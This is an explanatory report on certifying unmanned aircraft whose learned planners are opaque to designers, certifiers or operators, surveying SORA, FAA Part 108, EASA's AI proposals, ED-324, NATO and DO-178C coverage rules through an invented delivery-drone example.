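# Certifying unmanned systems whose decision algorithms operators cannot see

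## What certification asks, and to whom an algorithm is opaque

An unmanned system is an aircraft, vessel or ground vehicle with no crew on board, together with its control station and the data link between them. A remote operator supervises or commands it. Many unmanned systems now choose some of their own actions, such as a route, a speed, or a place to land after a failure. The operator sees the choice on a screen but often cannot see how the system arrived at it. Before such a system enters regular use, an authority usually has to determine, customarily through certification, that it meets certain rules.

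The running example is an invented fixed-wing delivery aircraft that flies at 25 metres per second. Its planner picks the route and, in an emergency, the landing site. The planner is a learned component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. One operator watches several of these aircraft on a display that shows each route but not the reasons for it. If the operator spends ten seconds trying to understand an unexpected turn, the aircraft flies another 250 metres in that time.

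### Certificates, permissions and declarations

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as a determination by an independent body that a system complies with regulations. It adds that the assessment is legal rather than scientific. The certifying authority therefore finds that the applicant has shown what the requirements demand, not that the aircraft is safe in every sense. A certification specification states what the applicant must show, and a means of compliance is a method that the authority accepts for showing it. The main means of compliance for civil aircraft software is DO-178C, a set of development objectives from the US standards body RTCA.

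European law defines certification more widely. EASA's *Article 1* (2018), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's online text of the opening articles of Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, defines it as recognition, after an appropriate assessment, that a person, organisation or piece of equipment meets the applicable requirements. The authority attests this with a certificate. It can certify equipment for controlling unmanned aircraft remotely, so it can examine the control station as well as the airframe. An aircraft's design receives a type certificate, which EASA's *Section I* (2018), from the same regulation, makes compulsory under the rules for crewed aircraft. Unmanned aircraft come under separate provisions.

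An operational approval concerns the flying. With it the authority permits an organisation to carry out a certain kind of mission under certain conditions, after looking at matters such as training, procedures and the people living under the route. An authority can certify a design and still refuse to let a company fly it over a city. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps the two matters apart in Part 108, its proposed rule for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. As the law firm behind DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) explains, a company with larger aircraft, larger fleets or routes over denser populations would need an operating certificate, while the manufacturer would answer separately for the aircraft. (Aviation law calls that company the operator. Here the word means only the person who supervises.)

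Under the proposed US rule, Part 108, manufacturers would declare compliance with FAA-accepted industry standards instead of seeking traditional certification. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* calls the outcome "airworthiness acceptance". EU law defines a declaration as a written statement, made under the sole responsibility of whoever makes it, that the requirements are met. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. A US regulation already in force, eCFR's *§ 107.160 Declaration of compliance*, lets an applicant declare that a small drone meets the requirements for two categories of flight over people.

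In EU law, the authority's oversight means continuous verification, and it covers declared products as well as certified ones. Under a declaration, however, the maker makes the first finding of compliance instead of the authority. This may matter little for a wing bracket, which any competent engineer can measure, but it matters a good deal for a learned planner, because the maker may be the only party to have examined its internal workings before the aircraft flies over houses.

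### How bad a failure would be

Authorities demand more evidence for functions whose failure would do more harm. Engineers list the ways a function can fail and classify each failure as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor, or having no safety effect. This classification determines the function's assurance level, the rigour its developers must apply, which ranges from A for catastrophic failures to E for failures with no safety effect. On a fly-by-wire airliner, the software that moves the control surfaces is level A because its failure could destroy the aircraft and kill everyone aboard, while the software that plays films in the cabin is level E.

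DO-178C requires nothing at level E, but at level A it requires tests showing that each condition in a program's branching decisions can change the outcome by itself. This requirement suits trained networks badly because they have hardly any branches to test. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) reports that the extent of military software testing also depends on the risk that the software poses to the system and its users.

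The assurance level depends on the function and the consequences of its failure, not on whether the algorithm is a neural network or opaque. An unmanned aircraft has nobody on board, so the people at risk are those under the flight path and those in other aircraft. The hypothetical planner therefore has no single obvious level, since a poor route over farmland only wastes battery, but a poor choice of landing site could bring the aircraft down in a playground.

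### Automation and autonomy

Fisher and colleagues call a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision and control. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) describes automation as a process that follows fixed rules, set in advance for all anticipated inputs; autonomy begins where nobody can write explicit rules for every situation. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020), a review covering underwater and aerial vehicles, distinguishes autonomy from automation by the ability to recognise a situation and decide between options.

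A system acts autonomously, rather than automatically, when nobody has fixed its response to the situation beforehand. If a written rule sends the invented aircraft to the nearest depot when its battery falls below a set reserve, the aircraft is acting automatically. When the motor stops and the planner picks one field out of forty, it is acting autonomously, because nobody chose that field in advance. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) repeats a popular shorthand, that an automatic system does exactly as programmed while an autonomous one can make choices. That distinction fails for a neural network, which also does exactly what its program computes.

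Most systems mix the two, so Fisher and colleagues grade autonomy on a seven-level scale adapted from one for road vehicles. Under *partial autonomy* the system has full control, but the operator must monitor it and be ready to intervene at once. Under *conditional autonomy* the operator can look away but must respond when the system requests it. Under *high autonomy* the operator may leave the system alone within stated circumstances. They separately grade scope, which is how much the system does by itself, and point out that a wider scope can force a lower level of autonomy. The invented operator has several aircraft to watch and cannot monitor each one continuously, so the arrangement is in practice conditional autonomy or higher, whatever the manual calls it.

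Fisher and colleagues observe that current approaches to certification often assume a finite set of hazards, which engineers can identify beforehand and which will not change during the system's life. Those assumptions are reasonable for the low-battery rule, because an engineer can list the ways a battery reading might be wrong. They do not hold when the system autonomously chooses among forty fields, each with its own walkers, cattle and power lines, because no list of the hazards is ever complete.

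### Trust and trustworthiness

Certification concerns a machine's trustworthiness, although people often speak of certifying a machine so that others will trust it. Trust is an attitude that one party holds towards another, while trustworthiness is a property of the party being judged. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review, reports that philosophers and psychologists agree on this distinction, and stresses that both trust and trustworthiness depend on the task and the situation. Lyons and colleagues, borrowing from organisational psychology, describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions with little ability to monitor them. An operator can have great trust in a bad planner and none in a good one.

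A serious objection to calling trustworthiness a fact about the machine is that the same machine can be trustworthy to one person and not to another. *Relativistic Conceptions of Trustworthiness* (2021), a paper on national identification systems, gives the example of a car that can be trustworthy to a terrorist or to the pedestrians in front of it, but not to both at once. Certification answers much of this objection because a specification sets in advance whose perspective counts. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US research body, bases its account of trustworthiness on whose trust is needed (a regulating authority's, for instance), how much confidence the risks and benefits call for, and how much the evidence justifies. Once a rule names people on the ground as those to protect, whether the aircraft endangers them is a question of fact. Whom the rule should protect is still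 a political decision that no test will settle.

"Trustworthy" is too broad a term to test directly. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) calls autonomous systems trustworthy when their design, engineering and operation produce good outcomes and mitigate harmful ones, but an inspector cannot tell from this definition what to test. The usual remedy is to divide trustworthiness into properties. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama et al., 2023) sorts the terms in the literature into eight categories: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, ethical conduct, and "regulatability", meaning how readily others can verify, explain and understand the system.

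Safety and accountability are trustworthiness properties. A trustworthiness component is a part or design measure that engineers include to secure such a property: a monitor, a backup controller, an explanation display, a decision recorder. The literature uses "component" for both, so safety may be called a component of trustworthiness and a processor a component of the aircraft. The distinction matters in practice because engineers can install a monitor, but properties such as safety emerge from how these measures and the aircraft's ordinary functions work together. A decision recorder, for example, greatly improves accountability but does not help keep the aircraft from flying into a playground. *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (2020) describes the order of work as analysing the hazards, defining measures to mitigate them, and then implementing those measures.

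### Opaque to whom?

Certifiers have traditionally examined mostly behavioural properties, which *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines as those that observers can define from inputs and outputs alone. The paper argues that AI systems need a further class of "cognitive" properties, which also depend on how the system decides. Fisher and colleagues give a reason why a certifier might care. One car breaks the speed limit because it holds a false belief about the limit, while another does so because speeding briefly looks like the only way to avoid a crash. Both are travelling at the same speed, but the first will speed again on the same road tomorrow and the second probably will not. Knowing a system's reasons therefore helps to predict its behaviour in untested situations.

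Those reasons can be hard to obtain. Frazer-Nash Consultancy's *Trustworthy AI* applies the military's four-step model of a decision (observe, orient, decide, act) and says that with machine learning at machine speed, every stage becomes opaque and only the action stays observable. That is a fair description of the operator's position, but opacity depends on who is looking. An algorithm is opaque to a person who cannot see its reasons, and at least three people matter here.

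A decision algorithm can be opaque to the system's designer, certifier or operator. It is opaque to the designer when even someone with access to every file cannot say why it produced a given output. The certifier judges the system on the authority's behalf, using evidence that the applicant supplies, and may lack an explanation either because nobody understands the software or because somebody withheld the explanation. The operator relies on training and on the operator interface, meaning the displays, alerts and controls. Lyons and colleagues note that the evidence required to create assurance varies widely between designers, testers, certifiers and users, and that learning software is the hardest part of the system for a certifier in particular to gain confidence in. The transparency standard IEEE P7001, as Chance and colleagues describe it, sets separate levels of transparency for five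 groups of stakeholders. An earlier IEEE document, cited by Fisher and colleagues, gives a looser principle that the basis of a decision should always be discoverable. This principle does not specify who should be able to discover the basis or how quickly, and Fisher and colleagues conclude that nobody could certify a system against the accompanying recommendation.

The invented aircraft shows that an algorithm can be opaque to the operator but not to the designer or the certifier. Its low-battery rule is a few lines of readable code, which the designer understands and the certifier can check in an afternoon. The operator only sees the route suddenly turn towards a depot, and the display would look the same whether the cause was the battery, weather, traffic or a software fault.

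Now suppose the maker bought the software that estimates remaining charge from a supplier who guards the code as a trade secret. The supplier's engineers understand the software, but the certifier does not unless the supplier shares its files. Chance and colleagues recognise this tension when they ask for explanations of decisions that still protect intellectual property. A contract or a legal power to inspect could remove this kind of opacity.

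Neither would make the planner less opaque. If the maker published every weight in the network, all the training data and the training code, a reader could reproduce each multiplication that led to a landing site and still not know why the planner chose the field by the river over the field by the road, or what it would do in a wind unlike any in its training. Disclosure cannot give the certifier that explanation, because the designer does not have it either. Abeywickrama and colleagues single out the same difficulty in specifying what a drone should do in situations beyond the limits of its training.

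The autopilot, which holds height and speed, runs on written control laws that the designer and certifier can both read. The operator never sees these laws and seldom needs to. The low-battery rule is opaque only to the operator, and a line of text on the display would fix that. The choices of route and landing site are opaque to the designer, the certifier and the operator. Adding a line of text is not a simple fix for these choices, because software can generate a plausible reason that may not match what the network computed.

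The landing site is the harder of the two because a wrong choice can injure people and leaves little time for anyone to object. Existing practice also relies most on the operator here. Lyons and colleagues point out that civil airworthiness certification relies heavily on the remote pilot to handle risks that arise in untested conditions. In the invented aircraft, the remote pilot has less information than anyone else involved.

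The remaining questions are how certification specifications affect which components engineers put around an opaque algorithm, and how an authority can certify what an aircraft does when the operator never sees the reasons for it.

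## Finding the rules that apply and what they exclude

The vehicle's type, weight and use, and the number of people beneath it, determine which rules apply, so an applicant can identify them before anyone examines the algorithm. It is harder to tell whether those rules allow an opaque decision function, because hardly any of them mention opacity. They limit things such as the training method, the severity of a failure or the operator's role, and an opaque planner often falls outside one of those limits.

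The effect of an exclusion depends on the type of document it appears in. If a law excludes a function, nobody may fly it under that law. If an industry standard excludes it, the maker loses a ready-made means of compliance but can still try to persuade the authority to accept another. Several of the documents below are drafts and are not yet binding.

### Assessing one operation at a time

European law sorts drone flights into three categories. Flights in the open category need no prior authorisation, but the operator must keep the aircraft in sight and always be able to intervene. The certified category covers the riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers, and requires a certified aircraft. In the specific category, which lies between them, the operator usually needs an operational authorisation based on a risk assessment. The hypothetical delivery aircraft flies out of sight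 over other people's houses, so its maker would start with the specific category.

The usual method of assessment is the ten-step Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. JARUS published version 2.5 in 2024, and EASA adopted it the following year as an acceptable means of compliance.

The company first describes the operation, including the aircraft, the area, the crew and the procedures. In the second step, it scores the risk to people on the ground, using the aircraft's size, its top speed and the highest population density beneath it. Suppose the aircraft has a wingspan of 2.5 metres and flies over villages with up to 500 people per square kilometre. The SORA table gives that combination a score of 5. In the third step, the company can lower the score to account for measures that reduce the harm. If most of the villagers are indoors,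 under roofs that would stop such a light aircraft, it can subtract one point, leaving 4.

The next three steps concern collisions in the air. The company places the airspace in one of four classes, from *a*, where other aircraft are very rare, to *d*, where they are common. Low flight over countryside, well away from airports, normally falls in class *b*. The company can then argue for a lower class, for example by flying only at certain hours. It must also show how its aircraft will avoid the remaining traffic.

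In the seventh step, the company combines the two results into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, or SAIL, which runs from I to VI. A ground score of 4 and air class *b* give SAIL III. (The SAIL describes a whole operation, whereas the assurance levels A to E describe single functions.) The eighth step covers containment, which concerns how reliably the aircraft will stay inside its approved area and who lives just outside it. In the ninth, the company addresses a list of safety objectives on matters such as design, maintenance, training and the operator interface. The SAIL determines how strictly the company must meet each one. At the lowest level of assurance, the company's own declaration may be enough, while at the highest an independent party has to check the evidence. In the last step, the company assembles and submits the evidence.

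The same aircraft, with the same planner, gets a different result over a town with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre. The ground score starts at 6, and the credit for roofs lowers it to 5. The result is SAIL IV, at which EASA expects to verify the design itself. If the company cannot justify the credit, the result is SAIL V and the aircraft needs a type certificate.

In full type certification, the authority and the manufacturer first agree which certification specifications apply to the design. The manufacturer then shows that the design complies with each of them across the whole range of conditions in which the aircraft may fly. The certificate covers the design, so another company can buy the aircraft without repeating the work, whereas a SORA authorisation covers only the operation that the applicant described.

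An opaque planner can therefore pass SORA fairly easily where few people are at risk. No step requires anyone to explain how the software chooses, although the objectives on design and on the operator interface become stricter as the SAIL rises. This is a sensible use of scarce engineering effort, but it relies on the operation staying as described. The ground score uses the densest part of the approved area, so it remains valid if the planner picks an odd route within that area, but not if it takes the aircraft outside. A company with a learned planner should therefore expect the most questions about containment.

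### Part 108 in the United States

CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial drones in the United States need an individual waiver to fly out of their operator's sight. For example, RTTNews/dpa-AFX's *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026) reports that the FAA let Skyways fly its autonomous V2 aircraft from a Shell site in Louisiana to an offshore platform. The flight includes a pipeline inspection and a simulated delivery. A waiver of this kind can cover almost any technology, but the next company has to apply for its own.

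Part 108 would replace most of these waivers with standing rules, but on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline, the August 2025 proposal was still the only public text. AVweb reported that day that the White House's regulatory review office had held the final rule since 10 July. The FAA had reopened comments on parts of the proposal in January 2026, after pilots' groups objected to giving drones right of way over some crewed aircraft.

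FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (beyond visual line of sight) sets out the main proposed limits. Aircraft could weigh up to 1,320 pounds and fly up to 400 feet high. The FAA would approve each area of operation and decide case by case whether an operator could fly several drones at once. Lower-risk operations would need a permit and higher-risk ones a certificate. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a training company's summary, adds that a delivery permit would cover up to 100 aircraft of at most 55 pounds each. A company would need a certificate to fly within half a mile of a group of 100 or more people, so it would need one in most towns.

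Nothing in the FAA's summary bars learned software. Whether a learned planner is allowed depends largely on what the industry standards behind the manufacturer's declaration eventually require. The proposal assumes a good deal of automation. A "flight coordinator", who would not need a pilot's certificate, would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary, and the manufacturer would state in its manual how many aircraft one coordinator may handle.

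That coordinator could give only high-level commands. According to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), many commenters objected that this removes human intervention as a safety backstop and would ground companies whose skilled pilots now fly by hand. Their case is good where one pilot flies one aircraft, but weaker for the invented operator, who could hardly take over one aircraft by hand without neglecting the others. In practice, the machine would choose the manoeuvre under the proposal, which does not specify how much of that choice the coordinator should understand.

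### EASA's levels and its proposed rules

EASA is writing rules specifically for artificial intelligence, starting from how work is divided between the software and its user. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels. At level 0 the software gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At level 1 it assists a person who decides. At level 2 it decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it. At level 3, "advanced automation", it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

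The invented planner spans the top two levels. Its rerouting function is plausibly level 2, because the operator has a minute to reject a proposed route. When the motor stops, the aircraft is already descending and the operator has little time to object, so the landing-site function is level 3 unless the maker can show that the operator oversees it. Adding a veto button may not be enough to justify level 2. EASA warns in the same paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

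The level matters because the first set of draft rules stops at level 2. EASA published the draft on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA presents the notice as a response to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems but leaves it to aviation law to apply them to aircraft. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers assistance and human-AI teaming, and systems built by supervised or unsupervised learning. Supervised learning trains software on examples with known right answers, while unsupervised learning has it look for patterns in data without such answers. EASA left reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, for a later extension. According to the trade blog 120magl, the draft also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that go on learning in service.

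These rules are generic, and a second proposal is meant to adapt them to each branch of aviation. EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists the regulations that EASA intends to amend, including the two main drone regulations and the one on the airworthiness of certified unmanned aircraft. EASA planned the second proposal for 2026, but its September 2026 paper lists only the first proposal among its recent publications. For now, a company applying under SORA does not have to meet the AI rules, but it would be unwise to ignore them when designing an aircraft that should fly for ten years.

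The third document is guidance. On 3 June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (software that reasons with explicit rules and facts) and level 3. Its scope includes operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August 2026. Of EASA's three documents, only this one covers the invented aircraft's landing decision, and it has the least legal force. An applicant can use it to learn what EASA is likely to ask, but cannot claim approval by following it.

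Even within their scope, EASA's papers do not require that anyone be able to explain every output. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by the helicopter and avionics engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes EASA's position. A safety-related application must be explainable to an appropriate extent, and where full insight into a model is out of reach, EASA expects additional safety measures to cover the remaining risk. The UK CAA has adopted the same approach. Its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* finds that CS-23, the specification for small aeroplanes, lacks adequate provisions for such systems. A special condition is an extra requirement that an authority writes when a design has features the existing specification does not cover, and this one treats the "black box" as a source of residual risk to mitigate.

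Some pilots would set a stricter limit. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association (ECA), a pilots' organisation, which considers black-box systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. ECA adds that the label "AI" does not justify a lower level of control or understanding. That is right, and assurance levels already reflect it because they do not depend on the technology used. But taken literally, the demand for understanding would exclude nearly every large neural network from the cockpit, including one that only finds runways in a camera image and whose every answer the pilot can check by looking out of the window. EASA's position seems better for functions like that. It is much harder to accept when a system chooses a landing site and nobody has time to check the choice.

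### The draft standard for machine learning

Engineers will also need a detailed standard like DO-178C, which they use for ordinary software. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been preparing one, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. The committee set out the limits of the first issue for the FAA in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems, but only models that developers train by supervised learning and then freeze, which excludes any model that adapts in service.

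The standard also covers nothing above assurance level C. Engineers must do the usual hazard assessment first, and if it puts the function at level A or B, they cannot use the standard. The committee presents this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues report more bluntly that its members have not agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B. EASA will likewise at first accept only applications whose learned parts contain no level A or B items. A maker cannot obtain a lower level simply by describing the network as a small part of a larger system.

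The standard also excludes human factors and information security. This is a considerable gap for an opaque algorithm, because the standard covers how to develop the planner but not what to show the person supervising it. The committee has set up separate groups on both subjects.

None of this is final. The committee received about 1,800 comments on its first ballot in April 2025 and was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the standard as a draft in October 2026, with a target date of 31 December. The reports on human factors and security had the same target date. A gap analysis of what reinforcement learning would require was due in June 2027, with a second issue of the standard to follow.

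The training method could therefore affect the hypothetical planner's chances of certification as much as its behaviour does. If the maker trained it on thousands of aerial photographs in which experts had marked the safe fields, the draft standard could apply at assurance level C or lower. If the planner learned by trial and error in a simulator, the draft does not apply at any level where the standard would matter. Planners trained in these two ways might pick the same field, and both would be opaque to the designer, the certifier and the operator.

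### Standards first or projects first

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's strategy as top-down and the FAA's as bottom-up. EASA wants policy, terms and objectives in place before it approves the first applications. The FAA prefers to take a real project, apply existing rules as far as they go, and settle the rest with the applicant in an "issue paper", which records how they resolved a novel certification question.

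The best example of the FAA's method is a function from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a small neural network. It chose the function deliberately because the stakes were low: the pilot can ignore the advice, so the function is level D. Collins submitted a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper setting out how evidence of this kind could show compliance. The FAA gave the network no relief for being only one part of a larger piece of software. (Cofer works for Collins, so this is the applicant's account of its own success.)

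The argument for the FAA's approach is that people write better rules after they have seen some evidence. An authority that has examined one real network knows which documents were useful. The FAA also regards drones and cargo flights as places to gain early experience, since fewer people are at risk. But lessons from an easy case may not apply to a harder one. The altitude function had a pilot to catch its errors and, presumably, an older algorithm to compare it with. The invented planner has no pilot, and its choices can't be checked against an older algorithm because no trusted program can already pick the best of forty fields.

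EASA's approach gives manufacturers a target from the start. This matters more for learned software than for ordinary software, because a company that discovers after training that it should have recorded where its data came from may have to collect the data again. Public drafts also give outsiders such as ECA a chance to object, which they do not get when an authority and a company settle matters between themselves. The drawback is delay. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA has worried that ED-324 would come too late to support its rulemaking, and the slip from June to December 2026 suggests that it had reason to worry.

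The two authorities disagree about what to examine. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 focuses on how developers build a model rather than on the finished product. The FAA would have applicants set requirements for measurable characteristics of the trained model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and its behaviour outside its design conditions, and then show that the deployed system meets them. An applicant could measure all of these on a network that nobody can explain. The FAA's AI roadmap also calls for decisions that are traceable to requirements and that humans can understand or oversee. The "or" matters for an opaque planner because an operator may be able to oversee it without understanding it.

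The two authorities differ less in practice than their labels suggest. Both begin with lower-criticality functions and models frozen before delivery, and both take part in the work on ED-324. EASA can also write special conditions for individual projects, so not every applicant has to wait for the rules. For the invented landing-site function, the difference is small at present because neither authority has a precedent that fits it.

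### Military aircraft, ships and road vehicles

NATO's airworthiness code for large unmanned aircraft, STANAG 4671, comes closest to explicitly excluding opaque systems. It applies to fixed-wing military aircraft between 150 and 20,000 kilograms that regularly share airspace with other traffic. It excludes non-deterministic flight, which it defines as flight whose profile is not determined beforehand or in which the crew cannot predict the aircraft's actions. NATO first issued the code in 2009, and the 2019 edition, AEP-4671, appears to be the latest public one. Contracts may cite an older edition, so an applicant should check the wording in the edition that applies.

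The word "non-deterministic" is misleading here. A frozen neural network is normally deterministic in the mathematical sense, because the same input always gives the same output. It still counts as non-deterministic under the NATO definition if the crew cannot predict that output, even if its designer understands every line of the algorithm. The invented aircraft's low-battery rule passes this test, because an operator who has learned the rule can predict a diversion to the nearest depot. The planner fails it, since no amount of training would let the operator predict which of forty fields it will choose.

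The exclusion puts such flight outside the code's scope but does not forbid it. A national military authority would have to add its own requirements. The invented aircraft is in any case civil and too light for this code. NATO has a companion code, STANAG 4703, for light fixed-wing aircraft.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, governs weapon systems that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban these systems, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Most such systems need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive also sets requirements for the operator interface. It does not cover unarmed platforms, so a military supply drone with the same planner as the invented aircraft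 would need no review under the directive, however opaque the planner was.

The rules for ships are at an earlier stage. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body for shipping, scheduled the adoption of a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships for May 2026 and planned a mandatory code to take effect in 2032. The code allows ships with nobody on board and does not restrict the type of algorithm. It requires a human master, who may be ashore, to be responsible for the ship and have the means to intervene. This requirement is easier to meet at sea than it would be in the air, because a cargo ship at 12 knots covers only about 60 metres in ten seconds. In open water the master will often have several minutes to ask why the ship has turned.

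For road vehicles, UL 4600 goes further than any of the aviation documents. This voluntary American standard for evaluating autonomous products was first published in 2020 and has been in its third edition since 2023. It applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, and it expressly covers machine learning. It excludes vehicles that rely on an attentive human driver, which is almost the reverse of EASA's first proposal. UL 4600 can be so permissive about technology because it prescribes neither a design nor a pass mark. Instead, the manufacturer must build an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and address a long list of hazards and pitfalls. An opaque algorithm is admissible if the argument withstands scrutiny, but the standard leaves others to decide how safe a vehicle must be.

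The table gives the position at the start of December 2026, with the invented aircraft in the last column.

| Rule or standard | Status | Admits | Excludes | The invented aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORA 2.5 (EU, specific category) | In use; EASA adopted it in 2025 | Any algorithm, if the evidence matches the SAIL | Operations whose ground score stays above 7 | Admitted: SAIL III over villages, SAIL IV over a town |
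| FAA Part 108 | Proposed in August 2025; final rule under review | Highly automated flight under a flight coordinator | Aircraft over 1,320 lb; flight above 400 ft or over large open-air gatherings | Probably admitted, if it meets the consensus standards |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025; second proposal planned for 2026 | Levels 1 and 2; supervised and unsupervised learning | Level 3; reinforcement learning; reportedly also catastrophic failures and learning in service | Route choice may fit; landing-site choice does not |
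| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance; comments closed in August 2026 | Adds level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Gives no approval by itself | Covers both choices, as guidance only |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft; due on 31 December 2026 | Frozen models from supervised learning, up to level C | Levels A and B; adaptive models; reinforcement learning; human factors; security | Depends on the training method and the hazard assessment |
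| STANAG 4671 (NATO) | Latest public edition apparently 2019 | Military fixed-wing aircraft of 150 to 20,000 kg | Flight that is not predetermined or that the crew cannot predict | Civil and too light; the landing-site choice would fail the predictability test |
| Directive 3000.09 (US) | Reissued in January 2023 | Autonomous weapons, after senior review | Unarmed platforms | Outside it |
| IMO code for autonomous ships | Voluntary code scheduled for May 2026; mandatory code planned for 2032 | Cargo ships with no crew on board | Ships without a responsible human master able to intervene | Outside it |
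| UL 4600 | Voluntary; third edition 2023 | Driverless vehicles, including those with learned components | Vehicles that rely on a supervising driver | Outside its main use, though the assurance-case method carries over |

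## How specifications shape the choice of components

A certification specification usually states what evidence the manufacturer must provide, rather than which parts the aircraft must contain. Engineers consider whether they can produce that evidence when they choose parts, so a record-keeping requirement can determine whether an aircraft uses a neural network.

### Tracing requirements to code

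DO-178C asks developers to write software requirements at two levels. Suppose the invented aircraft's low-battery rule also covers overheating. The high-level requirement might read "divert to the nearest depot if the battery is low or too hot". A low-level requirement adds enough detail to program from, such as the exact charge and temperature and how often to check them. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, go through the standard's objectives one by one and stress that developers must keep links in both directions between requirements, code and tests. The links from code back to requirements are especially useful because they reveal code that no requirement calls for.

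*Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) describes testing in two steps. Developers first check that their tests cover every requirement. They then run the tests and measure how much of the code was exercised, which engineers call structural coverage. If the tests miss some code, either a requirement is missing or the code does something nobody specified.

The measure becomes stricter with the assurance level. At level C the tests must run every statement, and one test with a low battery does that for the rule above. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false, so the developers need a second test with a healthy battery. At level A the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes a third test with a full but overheating battery. Developers who forgot to test for overheating could therefore pass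 at level B and fail at level A. According to *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024), the two higher levels also require independence, meaning that someone other than the developer verifies the result.

The coverage clause affects even the choice of programming language. Developers have to qualify the tools that measure coverage, which means showing that they are reliable enough. Rust is a newer language that prevents many memory errors, but the people adding coverage measurement to it are building much of the function into the compiler, so major parts of the compiler would need qualification too. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* concludes that this is feasible but would take considerable work. A maker with a deadline has good reason to choose an older language whose tools are already qualified, even if the maker's programmers would make fewer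 mistakes in Rust.

### A network that passes with one test

A very small neural network shows what goes wrong when developers apply these measures to learned software. It scores landing fields from two inputs, the clear length of the field in hundreds of metres (L) and the number of people the camera detects (P).

- unit 1 = max(0, 2L − P)
- unit 2 = max(0, P − 2L)
- score = unit 1 + unit 2

The planner chooses to land in the field with the highest score. The network's weights are the six multipliers (2, −1, −2, 1, 1 and 1), which came from training rather than from a programmer.

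For example, when a field is 300 metres long and has one person in it, unit 1 gives 5, unit 2 gives 0, and the score is 5. The same field would score 6 if it were empty, so the person lowers the score, as should happen under any sensible requirement. This single run executes every line. If the programmer wrote "max" as an if-statement that both units share, the run also takes both branches, because the sum is 5 in one unit and −5 in the other. The coverage tool reports 100% by the measures for levels C, B and A.

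Then twenty people arrive for a football match. Unit 1 now outputs 0 and unit 2 outputs 14, so the score is 14. The planner therefore ranks the occupied field above the empty one.

A fault like this could easily survive training. If the training photographs never showed more than a few people, unit 2 stayed at zero and training left its weights at their random starting values. In ordinary software, a programmer who wanted to treat crowded fields differently would have written separate lines for them, and the coverage tool would have marked those lines as untested. The network has no such lines to mark. Bezzecchi and colleagues make the same point about networks in general, and Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input achieved full code coverage.

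Counting active units instead of lines can still miss the fault. It would have shown that the first test left unit 2 at zero, but a second test with seven people activates that unit. Both units have then been active, so the score is 1, which looks like a pass even though the fault is still there. Researchers are working on better measures, though Dmitriev and colleagues judged in 2022 that new methods for such problems were often in their infancy.

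Tracing fails for a related reason. Suppose one requirement is that longer fields score higher and another is that people lower the score. The weight of 2 in the first line seems to implement the requirement about length, but it also implements the one about people, because it determines how many people it takes to switch unit 1 off. An engineer can work this out on paper for six weights, but with millions, nobody can say which weights implement which requirement, and Dmitriev and colleagues treat the tracing objectives as unachievable for such a model.

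Developers might try to avoid the problem by keeping a neural network's weights in a data file, separate from the code. DO-178C has a category for such files, meant for things like configuration tables, but it requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from a file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues judge this impossible for a large network, though it is practical for a short table.

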